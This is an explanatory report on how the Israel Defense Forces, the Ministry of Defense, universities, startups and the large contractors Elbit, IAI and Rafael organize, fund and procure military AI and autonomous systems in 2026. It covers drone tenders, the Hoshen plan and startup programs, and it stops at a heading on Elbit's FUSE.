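# Israeli defense companies, startups and universities in the IDF's push for autonomous warfare

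## What did the IDF announce in September 2026, and which body is the research hub?

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) already fights with many unmanned systems. Soldiers steer some of them remotely, while others have some autonomy, meaning they can do tasks such as navigating without step-by-step human control. According to L'Orient Today's *Israeli army to launch 'unmanned systems and AI' branch*, the army has used drones, unmanned vessels, remote-controlled vehicles and armored vehicles packed with explosives, and has until now spread unmanned systems and artificial intelligence (AI) across its ground forces, air force and navy. Much of this equipment comes from Israeli companies, ranging from the three big arms makers (Elbit Systems, Israel Aerospace Industries and Rafael) to startups a few years old.

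On 8 September 2026 the IDF's chief of staff, Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir, announced a new branch for unmanned systems and AI. The branch is separate from the Ministry of Defense's AI and Autonomy Administration, which has led Israeli military research in these fields since the turn of 2025 and which a January 2025 headline called a "hub". The Administration has a published mandate to work with companies and universities, but neither the IDF nor the ministry appears to have published a similar one for the branch.

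### The army and the ministry

The IDF and the Ministry of Defense are separate institutions under the same minister, currently Israel Katz. The IDF trains and fights under a chief of staff, its most senior officer. The ministry, a government department under a director general, runs research programs and places orders with companies. Those orders had doubled in a year, according to the ministry's *Israel MOD Director General Meets Leading Defense-Tech and Startup CEOs on Strategy* (2026).

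The ministry's Directorate of Defense Research and Development (DDR&D), also known by its Hebrew acronym, Mafat, is responsible for research. The military and the ministry are less separate than an organization chart would suggest. A brigadier general heads the directorate's military research unit, and the ministry's recent directors general have been reserve generals. Zamir has also worked in both institutions, which is one reason people confuse the two AI bodies.

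### The speech in Haifa

Zamir announced the new branch at a graduation ceremony for naval officers at the Haifa naval base, according to JNS's *IDF to launch new branch dedicated to AI, unmanned systems* (2026). Most of his speech concerned the Navy. He said that a sixth submarine was on its way from Germany, that new missile ships would follow, and that Hoshen, the IDF's multi-year force-buildup plan, put particular emphasis on the sea. The branch took up three short paragraphs of the Hebrew text, which the IDF published in full as Zamir (2026), *נאומו המלא של הרמטכ"ל, רב-אלוף אייל זמיר*.

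Zamir said he had decided the previous week to create a new arm of the IDF, the "Unmanned Systems and Artificial Intelligence" arm, to take charge of a fast-developing field. He said the IDF would have robotic capabilities at sea, on land and in the air, with machines working beside manned combat teams or on their own missions, and that these would make the force more effective in battle and save lives. He called this a once-in-a-generation change and said the IDF intended to lead the world in it. He had ordered the arm to open at the coming Hanukkah, which runs from the evening of 4 December to 12 December 2026.

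NEWSru.co.il's *ЦАХАЛ создает войска искусственного интеллекта и роботов* (2026), a Russian-language report from the next morning, also gave an organizational purpose, which was to bring the army's drones and autonomous systems under a single structure and speed up their development and their introduction in every theater. Zamir's own text does not include this purpose, but it is a sensible reading of the decision and fits the way the army had distributed its machines.

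The foreign press also changed other details of the Hebrew, some of which matter to industry. JNS reported that the branch "will develop" robotic systems, but Zamir did not say who would build them. He used a passive verb, roughly "robotic capabilities will be built". The only hint comes a few lines later, where he promised the sailors that the Navy too would benefit from the branch by taking in advanced and autonomous capabilities above and below the water. That sounds like a body that supplies the older services with equipment or expertise, at least as one of its jobs. The "missions of their own" sound more like those of a fighting force. Zamir did not choose between the two in Haifa, so a company could not tell from what he said whether the branch would be its customer, its development partner or only the eventual user of its product.

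The description of the missions also changed in translation. NEWSru.co.il called them "autonomous", but the Hebrew adjective means "independent", in contrast to machines that accompany manned teams. A remotely steered boat patrolling with no crewed vessel nearby would fit the Hebrew description. "Autonomous warfare", which appears in CTech's *IDF to create new branch for AI and autonomous warfare* and The JC's daily briefing, is also journalists' language. In the speech, Zamir used the word "autonomous" once, about the naval capabilities. The announcement is weak evidence of far-reaching plans for self-directing weapons, though the IDF may well have them.

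Zamir announced the founding of the branch in a graduation speech to naval cadets. He did not mention defense companies, startups, universities or the Ministry of Defense, the partners that would have to make the branch's machines. A graduation speech is an unlikely place to discuss procurement policy, so the omission is weak evidence of his intentions.

### The ministry's "hub"

Zamir founded both the research office and the branch, the office almost two years earlier. He became the ministry's director general in early 2023, and the ministry was publicizing the plan for the office by 23 February (Israel Ministry of Defense, *New IMoD Directorate will be Established to Lead Israel's Revolution in AI*, 2023). The office opened about 22 months later. On 10 December 2024, at a defense-technology summit held with Tel Aviv University, Zamir devoted much of his lecture to AI and autonomy and to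 his decision to set up a dedicated organization for them inside DDR&D. The Jewish Press (2024) reported that the ministry was already carrying out the decision.

Zamir inaugurated the Administration on Tuesday 31 December 2024. The ministry announced it the next day in *Israel MOD Establishes AI and Autonomy Administration* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2025), and Zamir called it the first new administration in over two decades. On 2 January 2025 the American trade paper Defense News published *Israel creates hub to hasten military AI, autonomy research* by its Israel correspondent, Greenberg (2025). The word "hub" comes from this headline and clearly refers to the AI and Autonomy Administration, which Greenberg described as a new office under DDR&D at the Ministry of Defense. The defense publisher Janes reported the same facts in Rozouvan's *Israel's Ministry of Defense creates AI and Autonomy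 Administration*.

The ministry says the Administration will "spearhead research, development, and force build-up efforts" in AI and autonomous systems for all the military branches. Force build-up means deciding what an army will consist of in future years, then equipping, organizing and training it accordingly. The ministry set up the office with the IDF to centralize work on these capabilities across the defense establishment. The office is meant to bring together experts from the IDF's technological units, academia, the defense industries and startups. Daniel Gold, the head of DDR&D, spoke of uniting everyone "from researchers to operators under one roof" and of partnerships with established and young firms across Israel's civilian technology sector.

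These statements of purpose, made at an opening ceremony, establish that dealing with companies and universities is part of the Administration's job. The ministry's announcement did not cover the Administration's budget, how it picks its partners or what a startup gets out of the arrangement.

Zamir's reasons at the time were similar to those he later gave in Haifa. He expected the new capabilities to reduce casualties, raise the tempo of operations and make better use of resources, and he foresaw "integrated teams of soldiers and autonomous systems". Greenberg connected this to a shortage of people. Israel had called up roughly 360,000 reservists since the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, and a third of them had served or were still serving more than 150 days. The IDF counted 891 soldiers dead and about 5,570 injured. Officials hoped to reduce the manpower and money needed for the wars. The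 shortage persisted in July 2026, when Zamir warned that the IDF was hovering at the minimum size it needed.

The ministry called the office a "directorate" in 2023 and an "administration" in 2025, and by the end of 2025 its English texts also used "AI and Autonomy PEO", apparently after the American "program executive office", a unit that manages a group of weapons programs. The office's head, Yaron Sarig, spoke at the Tel Aviv summit in December 2025, and his remarks appear in the Israel Ministry of Defense's *This is the First Robotics War* (2025). Sarig said that the office, working with the IDF, had accelerated developments from startups, defense contractors and research institutions to get them into the field. He also said that Israel had deployed tens of thousands of autonomous systems in the war, from drone swarms to ground robots. That figure deserves some caution because he gave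 no breakdown of it and did not define "autonomous", and he was speaking for the responsible office at an event meant to display new technology. His account of the office's partners is more useful here because it describes work already done, while the founding announcement described only an intention.

Zamir left the ministry to become the IDF's 24th chief of staff, and the ministry congratulated him on 5 March 2025 in *Defense Minister Katz Congratulates Lt. Gen. Eyal Zamir on Appointment* (Israel Ministry of Defense, 2025). The Administration stayed in the ministry under a new director general, Amir Baram. Zamir has therefore started one AI body in the ministry and another in the army. Maj. Gen. Eyal Harel was a guest at both events. He attended the Administration's inauguration as the IDF's head of planning and force build-up, and was commander of the Navy when Zamir greeted him in Haifa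 twenty months later.

CTech, an Israeli technology news site, treated the branch and the Administration as separate bodies in its report on the Haifa speech. It called the branch a further step in making AI and autonomy an organizational pillar of the military, which is CTech's interpretation but a plausible one. On paper, though, the two mandates overlap. The ministry gave the Administration responsibility for force build-up in AI and autonomy for every branch of the military, and Zamir has now put one branch in charge of the field. Neither institution seems to have explained publicly how these responsibilities are divided.

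### From "corps" to "branch"

The branch did not appear from nowhere in September. Zamir had been talking about it since early summer, under changing names.

On 29 June 2026 a one-line headline on the Israeli news site Walla, *הרמטכ"ל* (2026), reported the chief of staff as saying that the IDF would establish a robotics and drone "corps" (*hayil* in Hebrew). The name did not include AI. AI had been added by 8 July, when Zamir told graduates of the National Security College, which trains senior security officials, that the military would soon finalize what JNS's *Zamir* (2026) translated as a "General Staff organizational structure" for robotics, drones and AI. The General Staff is the IDF's high command. In the same speech he set the goal of world leadership in unmanned systems "in both defense and offense", which expresses the military ambition more plainly than anything he said about the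 branch in Haifa. Two months later the structure had become an "arm" (*zroa* in Hebrew), which the English-language press translates as "branch".

Reports since then conflict on whether the IDF has set up the branch yet. On 2 November, at a new IDF technology campus in Be'er Sheva, Zamir spoke to the General Staff and the brigade commanders about bringing AI into the army. According to *AI REVOLUTION*, on the American Orthodox Jewish site The Yeshiva World, the IDF had already "set up" the branch. The business daily Globes, in Weisberg (2026), *צה"ל מקים זרוע חדשה לבינה מלאכותית ולמערכות רובוטיות*, reported the same evening that the IDF was moving ahead with establishing it. A short item on the news site ynet, Ben Kimon (2026), *הרמטכ"ל על הטמעת ה-AI בצבא*, quoted Zamir's warning that commanders who cannot use technology well will fail in their missions, but did not mention the branch.

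Later reporting supports Globes. On 2 December, Zamir returned to Tel Aviv University for another defense-technology conference. He said there that he had already announced the creation of new branches for AI, robotics and space, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Eyal Zamir warns how AI 'allows enemies to narrow tech gaps'*. Sky News Arabia's report of that day, *الجيش الإسرائيلي يستعد لإنشاء قيادة عسكرية لشعبة "الفضاء*, described continuing efforts to create the unmanned and AI branch. "Set up" in November most likely meant that the decision had been made but the organization did not yet exist.

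In its coverage of the Be'er Sheva speech, The Yeshiva World mentioned both the branch and an AI division inside the IDF's communications and cyber defense directorate. That division is Bina, which the IDF had announced in January 2026. It is not part of the Administration or, as far as anyone has said, of the branch. Since another part of the army also has "artificial intelligence" in its title, it is hard to say which would handle non-robotic software, such as a program that helps a commander sift intelligence.

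### What the names leave open

The word *zroa* is the best evidence that the new body's commander will hold a high rank. Zamir used the same word in that speech for the Navy, whose commander is a major general. L'Orient Today, citing Israeli media, called the new body a "fourth branch", after the ground forces, air force and navy. If that is right, its commander would be a peer of the heads of those services.

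The change from "corps" in June to "arm" in September was not necessarily a promotion, though, since Zamir called the Navy both *zroa* ("arm") and *hayil* ("corps") in Haifa. The English labels are looser still. On 20 October, ynet's English site mentioned in a subheading that the army was establishing a "robotics brigade". The article underneath, Ben Kimon (2026), *Israel unveils new IDF 'Space Force' to prepare for warfare beyond Earth*, is about a Space Brigade, and it is unclear whether the robotics brigade is the branch under another name or some smaller unit. Hebrew uses *hativa* for both a combat brigade and a division of a headquarters staff, so "brigade" is quite possibly a loose translation.

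The Space Brigade is still a useful comparison. It will sit inside the IDF's Planning Directorate under a brigadier general, and Ben Kimon described its work as coordinating technology, training and long-term planning. Six weeks later The Jerusalem Post called it a "branch", in the same sentence as AI and robotics. Zamir said it would eventually become an independent command, with a major general on the General Staff beside the heads of the air force and navy. The newspaper reported no such promise for the unmanned branch, which may have a major general from the start, as *zroa* implies, or Zamir may not have decided.

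The answer matters to companies because a service with its own seat on the General Staff can press for its own requirements and share of the budget, while a coordinating staff has to persuade the services that have them. The IDF also does not appear to have said whether existing drone and robot units will move to the branch or stay with the forces that operate them now.

As of 5 December, the first full day of Hanukkah, no report of an opening ceremony or a first commander's name seems to have appeared, though the festival runs for another week. The Space Brigade, which the IDF made public six weeks after the Haifa speech, has had a designated commander, Brig. Gen. S., since October, when the appointment still needed Katz's approval.

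## How does a robotic system get from a military need to a purchase?

Usually, a part of the IDF says what it needs, the Planning Directorate fits the need into the army's multi-year plan, and DDR&D pays for research and trials. The ministry's Defense Procurement Directorate then signs a contract, and soldiers receive the machine. Some purchases skip a step. For example, a cheap drone that companies already know how to build needs little research, and DDR&D sometimes signs purchase contracts itself.

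The new branch has no documented role in this process yet. No published source shows that it has its own budget or the power to buy, although it may get either once it opens.

### Who does what

The drone purchase with the fullest public record is a 2025 order for 5,000 small attack drones. The IDF's Ground Forces led the project with the Technological and Logistics Directorate, which equips and maintains the army, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD to Procure Thousands of Drones from XTEND* (2025). Defense Mirror's *Israel Chooses Xtend to Supply 5,000 Combat Drones to IDF Ground Forces* identifies the managing units as an armaments department in the Ground Forces and a land technology division in the logistics directorate. The offices that defined and managed this purchase therefore belonged to the future user, and no AI office appears among them.

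The Planning Directorate weighs such needs against each other. Its chief, Maj. Gen. Hidai Zilberman, leads the Hoshen plan, and about 12 teams began defining their goals for it before it took effect, The Jerusalem Post reported. The directorate also argues for the army's funding. *IDF warned Netanyahu of looming budget crisis for a year* (Yehoshua, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the government sent the directorate's chief to explain the army's budget shortage to the opposition leader, Yair Lapid. Brig. Gen. Nir Weingold heads the ministry's Budget Department and is also economic adviser to the chief of staff, so he answers to both the ministry and the army.

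DDR&D funds the research. Calcalist's *Israel will deploy units combining human fighters with autonomous tools* lists the offices inside it, which include the AI and Autonomy Administration, a missile defense organization, a space and satellite administration and a separate administration for unmanned aircraft. DDR&D also asks companies what they can offer. The Israel Ministry of Defense's web page *MAFAT For Startups* includes two requests for information addressed to drone makers, one about drones that can maneuver in urban areas and the other about aircraft for medium payloads. A request for information doesn't commit the ministry to anything, but it often comes before a tender.

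No single body appears to run all the trials. DDR&D pays for some feasibility tests through its startup programs, and the logistics directorate hosts others at its sites. In one case, DDR&D funded, helped develop and bought the same systems. In December 2024 it completed contracts worth about $40 million with Elbit for drones and autonomous systems that the two had developed with the Ground Forces, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Purchases Advanced Drones and Autonomous Systems from Elbit Systems* (2024).

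More often the buyer is the Defense Procurement Directorate, under Ze'ev Landau. It divides its work by type of equipment, which explains why its air and naval unit bought the infantry's attack drones. The largest deals go to more senior officials. For new fighter jets, the IDF presented its recommendations to the ministry's director general, and the plan was then due to go to the defense minister and a cabinet procurement committee headed by the prime minister, according to Ynetnews' *F-35 or F-15I?*. A far smaller order, such as a few thousand cheap drones, probably never reaches the cabinet.

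Then units have to field the product, and the IDF is creating new ones to do so. On 9 November Zamir decided to give the Golani and Nahal infantry brigades one new battalion each specializing in drones, robotics, surveillance and precision munitions. The Ground Forces and the Manpower Directorate are setting up the battalions, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF to form specialized infantry battalions within Golani, Nahal brigades*.

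The Ground Forces are also planning a corps to defend against low-flying drones, which The Jerusalem Post's *New IDF corps to be established to counter low-altitude drone threats* described in October. The commander of the Ground Forces, Maj. Gen. Nadav Lotan, intends to build it from five battalions that guard the borders with Jordan and Egypt and the West Bank barrier, and they would keep those duties. A tactical air defense battalion from the war would probably become the sixth, and a new school would train soldiers in defensive drone work. The hardest drones to stop trail a fiber-optic cable and so cannot be jammed. Armies usually stop them with nets, interceptor drones and gunfire, so the corps would buy robotic products other than the attack drones that infantry units want.

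Bina, the army's AI division, is mainly a developer. It took over most of the army's existing AI units, along with the computing unit Mamram and the school that trains military programmers, according to Ynetnews' *IDF reveals new 'AI brigade' that will 'turn one tank into 100'*. Its parent directorate had recently built a tool that transcribes the IDF's radio networks in real time, so that a brigade commander can query it instead of asking for a status report. A company that sells similar software may have to compete with the army's own programmers.

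Swan (2026) reported in *Robotics wars* that the branch would oversee the deployment of robotic systems in the air, on land and at sea, which would put it at the last step, fielding. The branch might also write requirements for the services, and Zamir's hint that the Navy would benefit from it is weak evidence of this. Writing requirements would give the branch considerable influence over purchases even without a budget.

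### Where the remits overlap

A company with a small self-navigating aircraft could plausibly approach either the AI and Autonomy Administration or the administration for unmanned aircraft, both inside DDR&D. The ministry has not published how it divides responsibility between them. It may have a workable division internally, and Gold said when the AI and Autonomy Administration was founded that it would work with the other development administrations.

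Software is divided as well. Both the Administration and Bina have a mandate to lead military AI, one for the whole defense establishment and the other for the army. In practice Bina probably writes more of its own code while the Administration works more through outside partners, but neither body has published that arrangement. Bina does not even handle all of its directorate's dealings with industry. A sister division under Brig. Gen. Yael Grossman is responsible for force-building and for partnerships with defense companies. (Ynetnews calls it the "Manpower Building Division", which looks like a mistranslation of "force-building".)

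More organizations may work on defense against drones than on any other field. Calcalist's *The startups arming the IDF* reported that the Administration's tasks included finding ways to detect and intercept drones. The Ground Forces now want a corps to counter them. A spectrum warfare center in the communications directorate brought down about a quarter of the drones launched at Israel over two years, according to Ynetnews. Some of this overlap is an ordinary division of labor between developing a weapon and using it, but all three organizations have reason to want a say in what the ministry buys.

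The Jerusalem Post adds Military Intelligence to that list because one of the directorate's units already flies reconnaissance drones for ground troops. In October the newspaper gave its own assessment that the directorate would help decide the type and scale of drone purchases. In November it wrote that Military Intelligence "is therefore expected" to do so, but it cited no new evidence, so this remains a reasonable guess.

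The branch's title is broad enough to overlap with the work of nearly all these bodies. Yet two months after the Haifa speech, the Ground Forces were still setting up their own robotics battalions, which suggests that the services do not intend to wait for the branch before equipping themselves.

### The rules for buying

Israel's 1993 defense tender regulations, as amended through March 2022, govern purchases by the Ministry of Defense, which they define to include the IDF. So if the branch does receive money to spend, it will have to follow the same rules as the procurement directorate unless the government changes them.

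As far as possible, the ministry must buy through a public tender open to any qualified supplier, even where the regulations permit another route. Officials may choose a narrower route only after considering a public tender, and only if the choice is justified and reasonable in the circumstances.

The regulations allow the ministry to hold a closed tender, inviting only selected suppliers, for research and development, for weapons and command systems, for classified deals, and for goods whose manufacture requires the ministry to invest in production facilities. Most military robots probably fall into at least one of these categories. In a closed tender, the ministry must invite at least five companies from its lists of recognized suppliers, or all the suitable ones if there are ten or fewer. Other recognized suppliers that meet the requirements may ask to join. A startup that has not registered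 as a supplier cannot compete, which is why fast registration matters so much in the programs for small companies.

Tenders for research, weapons and several other categories allow negotiation. The ministry publishes its criteria, mainly price and the bidder's technical, professional and managerial suitability, and the weight of each. The tender committee may then negotiate with every bidder above a set score, but must stop once the bidders submit final offers. Negotiation suits a product such as an autonomous drone, because the army may not know exactly what is possible until it has talked to the makers.

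The ministry can also buy without a tender. An exemption committee has to approve or recommend most such deals. A representative of the director general chairs it, and its members include a representative of the public and the ministry's accountant or a deputy. The committee's refusal is final, but if it recommends an exemption for a larger deal, a more senior official still has to agree.

Several exemptions allow the ministry to order directly from a large contractor without a tender. The ministry may buy from the only company in Israel that has the product, or the necessary technology or infrastructure, if a professional in the ministry certifies this in writing and a tender with foreign bidders would be inappropriate. The director general must also approve such purchases above NIS 1.8 million. The ministry may also order without competition to keep a production line open for security reasons,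 if a tender would probably close it. It may also continue with the same company until the end of a single project, for economy or efficiency. A contractor that has spent years developing a system with DDR&D is well placed to qualify for one of these exemptions.

In April 2026 the procurement directorate placed multi-year orders with Elbit for aerial munitions worth over $200 million, about NIS 600 million, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Israel MOD Procures Over $200M Elbit Systems Aerial Munitions* (2026). Multi-year orders give a manufacturer a reason to hire and enlarge its factory, while a one-time purchase of drones may not.

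Urgency is another ground for exemption from a tender, and the regulations include the IDF's urgent operational and training needs. The ministry must do everything it can to keep deals from becoming urgent. The director general can also exempt a deal whose disclosure would seriously harm national security. Very small purchases need no tender. The basic limit in the 2022 text is NIS 22,000, enough for six of the attack drones the army ordered in 2025.

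For a startup, the most relevant exemption covers testing or first development of an original defense idea that its owner brings to the ministry unprompted. The committee must record either that the ministry asked others for ideas and nobody answered, or why there was no point in asking. The director general must also approve. The exemption can lead to a pilot, but the ministry needs another legal ground to buy the finished product in quantity.

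The rule on follow-on deals helps only a little. The ministry may place further orders without a tender within three years, on terms at least as good, but together they may not be worth more than the first deal. The director general has to approve any orders beyond half that value. If the first deal was a NIS 1 million trial, the company could ordinarily receive another NIS 1 million, which is not enough to buy a fleet. The director general can lift the limits in special circumstances. Otherwise, the company needs another exemption or has to win a tender, quite possibly against larger rivals that saw the pilot succeed.

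### Fast tracks for startups

Weingold, then head of planning at DDR&D, said in 2025 that the ministry had for years been used to working with Elbit, Rafael and IAI. Startups work on a different timeline, he said, because their investors want to see products and revenue. DDR&D has responded with several programs, most aimed at the early stages.

The best-known route is the Israel Ministry of Defense's *Green Lane*, for companies with annual revenue up to NIS 25 million. It offers them quicker supplier registration, a DDR&D project officer to help with the bureaucracy, and the option to keep their intellectual property. Participants get two years before they need ISO certification, a common proof of quality management. For companies with at most ten employees, on orders up to NIS 5 million, the ministry also promises payment within 30 days and waives financial guarantees for some stages of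 the work. A startup that can deliver thousands of drones is probably too large to qualify for these last two benefits.

Other programs pay for pilot projects. INNOFENSE takes technology at an early stage, while INNOTAL takes more mature products and tests them for the logistics directorate. DDR&D and the Israel Innovation Authority, the state agency that funds civilian research and development, run Meimad, a grant program for technologies with both military and civilian uses. Globes' *Defense Ministry orders boost Israeli startups* gives results for INNOFENSE and INNOTAL at the end of 2025, and Globes' *Jump in Defense Ministry orders from Israeli startups* gives Meimad's results from a year earlier.

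| Program | What a company receives | Published results |
|---|---|---|
| Green Lane | Faster registration and easier contract terms | 295 registered companies, 77 of them new in 2025 |
| INNOFENSE | NIS 200,000 and a six-month feasibility test | 24 of 72 companies received follow-on orders, worth over NIS 55 million |
| INNOTAL | On-site tests, with a possible purchase within six months | 2 of the first 10 companies received follow-on orders, worth NIS 4.5 million |
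| Meimad | A grant at the proof-of-concept stage | 41 of 73 recipients had received DDR&D orders and a supplier number |

A third of the INNOFENSE companies later received orders, a respectable rate for technology this immature. The orders were small, averaging about NIS 2.3 million. The rate seems to have risen quickly. At the end of 2024, Globes reported that only five of the program's first 58 startups had received orders during the war. Either many orders were placed in 2025 or DDR&D changed what it counted.

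The ministry does not appear to publish an average time from pilot to order. The closest thing to an official figure is INNOTAL's six months, which the program describes as possible for successful companies. The INNOFENSE test alone takes six months, and success may lead only to a further development contract. A company that starts in INNOFENSE will probably need well over a year to begin selling in quantity.

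Orders to startups have grown a great deal, though the official totals are hard to compare. DDR&D counted NIS 601 million in orders to 86 startups and small companies from October 2023 to September 2024, five times the previous year's figure. Calcalist reported NIS 1.2 billion in orders to about 300 startups for calendar year 2024. The periods overlap, but both the totals and the company counts differ so much that DDR&D was probably counting different things. About a quarter of the 2025 total of NIS 1.08 billion came from foreign customers, so the ministry itself spent closer to NIS 800 million.

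The Israel Ministry of Defense reported about NIS 1 billion in orders for the first half of 2026, double the figure for the same period of 2025, and said it oversaw 322 defense-technology companies. Orders grew even though a colonel in charge of economic planning had told Globes in January to expect a smaller defense budget in 2026. The ministry's announcement did not separate foreign orders from domestic ones.

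Autonomous platforms, mostly drones and ground robots, took the largest share of the 2025 total, at 32.5 percent, up from 26.4 percent the year before. AI and digital products took 19.9 percent, up from about 11 percent. Research and development accounted for about 35 percent of the year's orders and equipment for about 41 percent, so DDR&D now buys a fair amount from startups as well as funding their development work. Even so, almost half of the 152 companies with deals that year were at the pre-seed or seed stage, the earliest investment stages, when many firms have nothing to sell yet.

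These sums are small compared with the 2026 defense budget, a record NIS 184 billion according to *Israel plans $133B military buildup, but who will pay?* (Cohen, 2026). If orders in the second half of the year match those in the first, startups will have received about NIS 2 billion in orders, or roughly 1 percent of the budget. The comparison is rough because the budget also covers salaries and operations, which startups can't bid for.

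### A tender for 5,000 drones

The 2025 attack-drone order shows how a military need becomes a purchase when the product is simple and the buyer wants a low price. The order was for first-person-view (FPV) drones, which have almost no autonomy. A soldier wearing video goggles flies them by hand and crashes them into a target.

The need was familiar by then, since both sides in Ukraine were using such drones in enormous numbers. Globes had reported that the tender would come out in August 2024. It came out later and covered only attack drones, according to *IDF issues tender for 5,000 Israeli-made attack drones* (Globes, March 2025). The ministry wanted 5,000 drones from Israeli companies, with ground stations, carrying bags, a training system and maintenance. The winner also had to set up a local production and assembly line.

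About 25 of the ministry's existing Israeli suppliers registered, including Xtend, Robotican, Tehiru, CopterPix and Dronix. The process resembles a closed tender, although Globes did not name the legal category. Bids were due in early March. Globes expected a price between NIS 3,000 and NIS 10,000 per drone and thought the ministry might later double the quantity and add a second supplier. Globes considered Dronix the favorite and Xtend another strong candidate.

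The specification caused an argument inside the ministry because it called for analog communications and named a video transmitter from a company in Hong Kong. DDR&D, which had encouraged Israeli companies to develop digital links that would be harder to intercept, at first opposed the Chinese part. The alternative would have cost tens of dollars more per drone. Supporters answered that the transmitter only sent pictures one way, to the operator's goggles, and that the Ground Forces would "sterilize" it against hacking. The part stayed in, so DDR&D can evidently lose a dispute over technology when the buyer is set on a low price.

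The ministry announced on 20 August 2025 that Xtend had won the tender, a little over five months after the deadline for bids. Globes' *Xtend to supply Israeli army with 5,000 assault drones* put the price at about NIS 3,500 a drone, or about NIS 17.5 million for all 5,000. Operating stations and goggles brought the total to about NIS 20 million. The losing bidders included Robotican, Tehiru, CopterPix and Elbit. Each drone would carry 2.5 kilograms. Xtend did not yet offer this model, so the ministry was ordering a simple, low-priced drone that the company still had to build. The Jerusalem Post reported that delivery would begin "in the coming months", with training for the soldiers.

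The contract included an option for 5,000 more drones. Under the tender regulations, the ministry may use an option from a tendered contract without a new competition, and for the first three years it does not need the exemption committee's approval. There is no public record of whether the ministry has used this option.

Some of the drones may have reached soldiers by April 2026, when an IDF spokesman said that a commando unit had killed a Hezbollah fighter with an assault drone. The drone was probably an Xtend model, according to Globes' *IDF to issue tender for 12,000 Israeli-made assault drones*, but it could have come from an earlier order, since Xtend had supplied the IDF with attack drones before.

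The same article described a much larger requirement, for 12,000 drones with features such as night vision, at NIS 20,000 to 25,000 each. That is six or seven times the price of the 2025 drones, and the specification no longer required Chinese electronics. Globes put the total at NIS 30 million, but its own quantity and prices give NIS 240 million to 300 million, so the newspaper probably left out a zero. The bidders included Xtend, Robotican and Ondas, an American-listed group with Israeli subsidiaries.

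In July 2026 the ministry chose two companies, Kela and eyesAtop, for Digital Bat, a program for several thousand inexpensive drones that can fly autonomously and in swarms. It then reopened the process and added a third supplier, Ondas's subsidiary Airobotics, which had competed and lost, according to Calcalist's *Israel's attack-drone tender takes an unexpected turn*. The Jerusalem Post wrote that Ondas had beaten Elbit and Rafael, but did not mention that the process had been reopened. Security sources told Calcalist that the ministry had kept the right to add suppliers and wanted more than one production line in case of disruption. The regulations have an exemption for vital goods that need several Israeli suppliers, but the ministry has not said which rule it used.

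Digital Bat may be the same tender as the one for 12,000 drones. Calcalist's estimate of several hundred million shekels fits the corrected total, and Ondas bid in both. But Globes described drones that a soldier could fly manually, while Calcalist stressed autonomy, and neither newspaper connected the two tenders. The exact quantities and prices in Digital Bat are secret. As the drones become more autonomous and the orders larger, outsiders may find these orders harder to follow than the modest one of 2025.

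### Hoshen and the demand for Israeli arms

Hoshen, the IDF's multi-year plan, runs from 2026 to 2030. Its aims are readiness for war, recovery from the last war, and preparation for future threats. Levaton's *Zamir unveils multi-year plan for reinvigorating IDF after two years of war* lists data, AI, and greater use of robotic and autonomous platforms among the plan's priorities. The IDF can revise the plan once a year, so a technology that proves itself in 2027 can be added without waiting until 2031.

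At a special discussion on force build-up in August 2026, Zamir put robotics and autonomous systems at the center of his plan, first in the air and on land and later at sea, according to Walla. Its headline already used the term "robots arm". The plan also included new divisions and brigades, more reservists and fighter jets, all of which need funding too. The Yeshiva World reported in November that Zamir's plan for mixed manned and unmanned forces was part of Hoshen. Any money for the branch would presumably come through Hoshen, but no published version of Hoshen includes a figure for the branch or for robotics as a whole.

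The government told the IDF to plan on NIS 350 billion over ten years, which Defense Minister Katz described as additional to regular defense spending. Hoshen covers the first five years. Ynetnews reported that the IDF would have to fund about NIS 100 billion of the total from its own savings. In August 2026 Netanyahu sought to raise the total to NIS 400 billion, according to *Netanyahu seeks $13.7 billion increase to defense buildup plan* (Azulay, 2026). The Finance Ministry warned that the increase could mean higher taxes.

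The plan's first purchase was two fighter squadrons, one of F-35s from Lockheed Martin and one of F-15IAs from Boeing, for tens of billions of shekels, according to the Israel Ministry of Defense's *IDF to Receive Two New Fighter Squadrons* (2026). That is at least about a thousand times the value of the Xtend order. In July the IDF and the ministry were preparing a further joint plan to spend NIS 130 billion on aircraft, munitions and factories, The Jerusalem Post reported. Cheap drones hardly compete with jets for money, but large unmanned ships and combat aircraft would, so the branch's lack of a known budget could matter more for them.

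The factories in that plan serve a second aim, to make more weapons in Israel. Katz told All Israel News that countries everywhere were competing for the same shells and artillery, and that the government had concluded Israel must produce as much as it can. He called the program "Magen Israel", or Shield of Israel. At his August meeting with startup chief executives, Baram promised to support long-term contracts and called their companies part of the answer to dependence on foreign supply. He also said the ministry needed both the startups and the large manufacturers.

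This policy should raise both demand and prices for makers of robotic systems. The drone tenders already show both effects. In 2025 the ministry required an Israeli assembly line but accepted a Chinese transmitter to save money. A year later it wanted more than twice as many drones, without the requirement for Chinese electronics, and was apparently willing to pay several times as much for each. Better features explain part of the price increase. The policy also favors companies that can build a production line, usually large contractors or startups with wealthy investors.

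All of this depends on money that the government had not secured by the autumn. In July the ministries agreed on NIS 159 billion for the coming year, but a gap of NIS 25 billion remained, and officials admitted to Globes that the deal was meant to put off the problem until the election. Later that month a ministerial committee approved NIS 70 billion of purchases without identifying a source of funds (זגריזק, 2026, *הממשלה אישרה 70 מיליארד שקל לביטחון, אך לא מצאה מקור תקציבי*). By mid-September the army was about NIS 40 billion short for operations and force build-up, according to Yehoshua. In October the Finance Ministry was planning cuts elsewhere to fund a larger defense budget, which defense officials dismissed as "spin" (Globes, 2026, *Treasury plans spending cut to fund increased defense budget*).

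The defense establishment has an interest in making the shortage sound severe, and its officials say they cannot publish the full details. They did tell Yehoshua, however, that production lines at Israeli defense companies could stop without an agreed budget. A large contractor with many export orders could probably survive a delay of some months, but a startup that has hired workers and built an assembly line for a single IDF order might not.

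## What are the large contractors building?

Elbit, IAI and Rafael are building drones, ground robots, unmanned boats and submarines, and software that lets a few soldiers direct many machines at once. Elbit has publicized this work heavily, and in September 2026 it presented a range of autonomous weapons under the name FUSE. IAI and Rafael are better known for missile defense, though both have made unmanned systems for decades.

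Elbit, at least, can survive late payment by the state. In November 2026 it announced that the ministry, which owes it an enormous sum, had agreed to pay it tens of millions of dollars in compensation, the news site ynet reported (Zomer, 2026, *הרווח של אלביט זינק דרמטית בעקבות התיאבון של מערכת הביטחון*). Elbit's quarterly profit still rose by a third, to $178 million. Zomer attributed the growth mainly to sales of munitions and drones to the IDF. Elbit's order backlog reached $33 billion, according to *Elbit Systems beats analysts; order book reaches new peak* (Globes, 2026).

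### Elbit's FUSE

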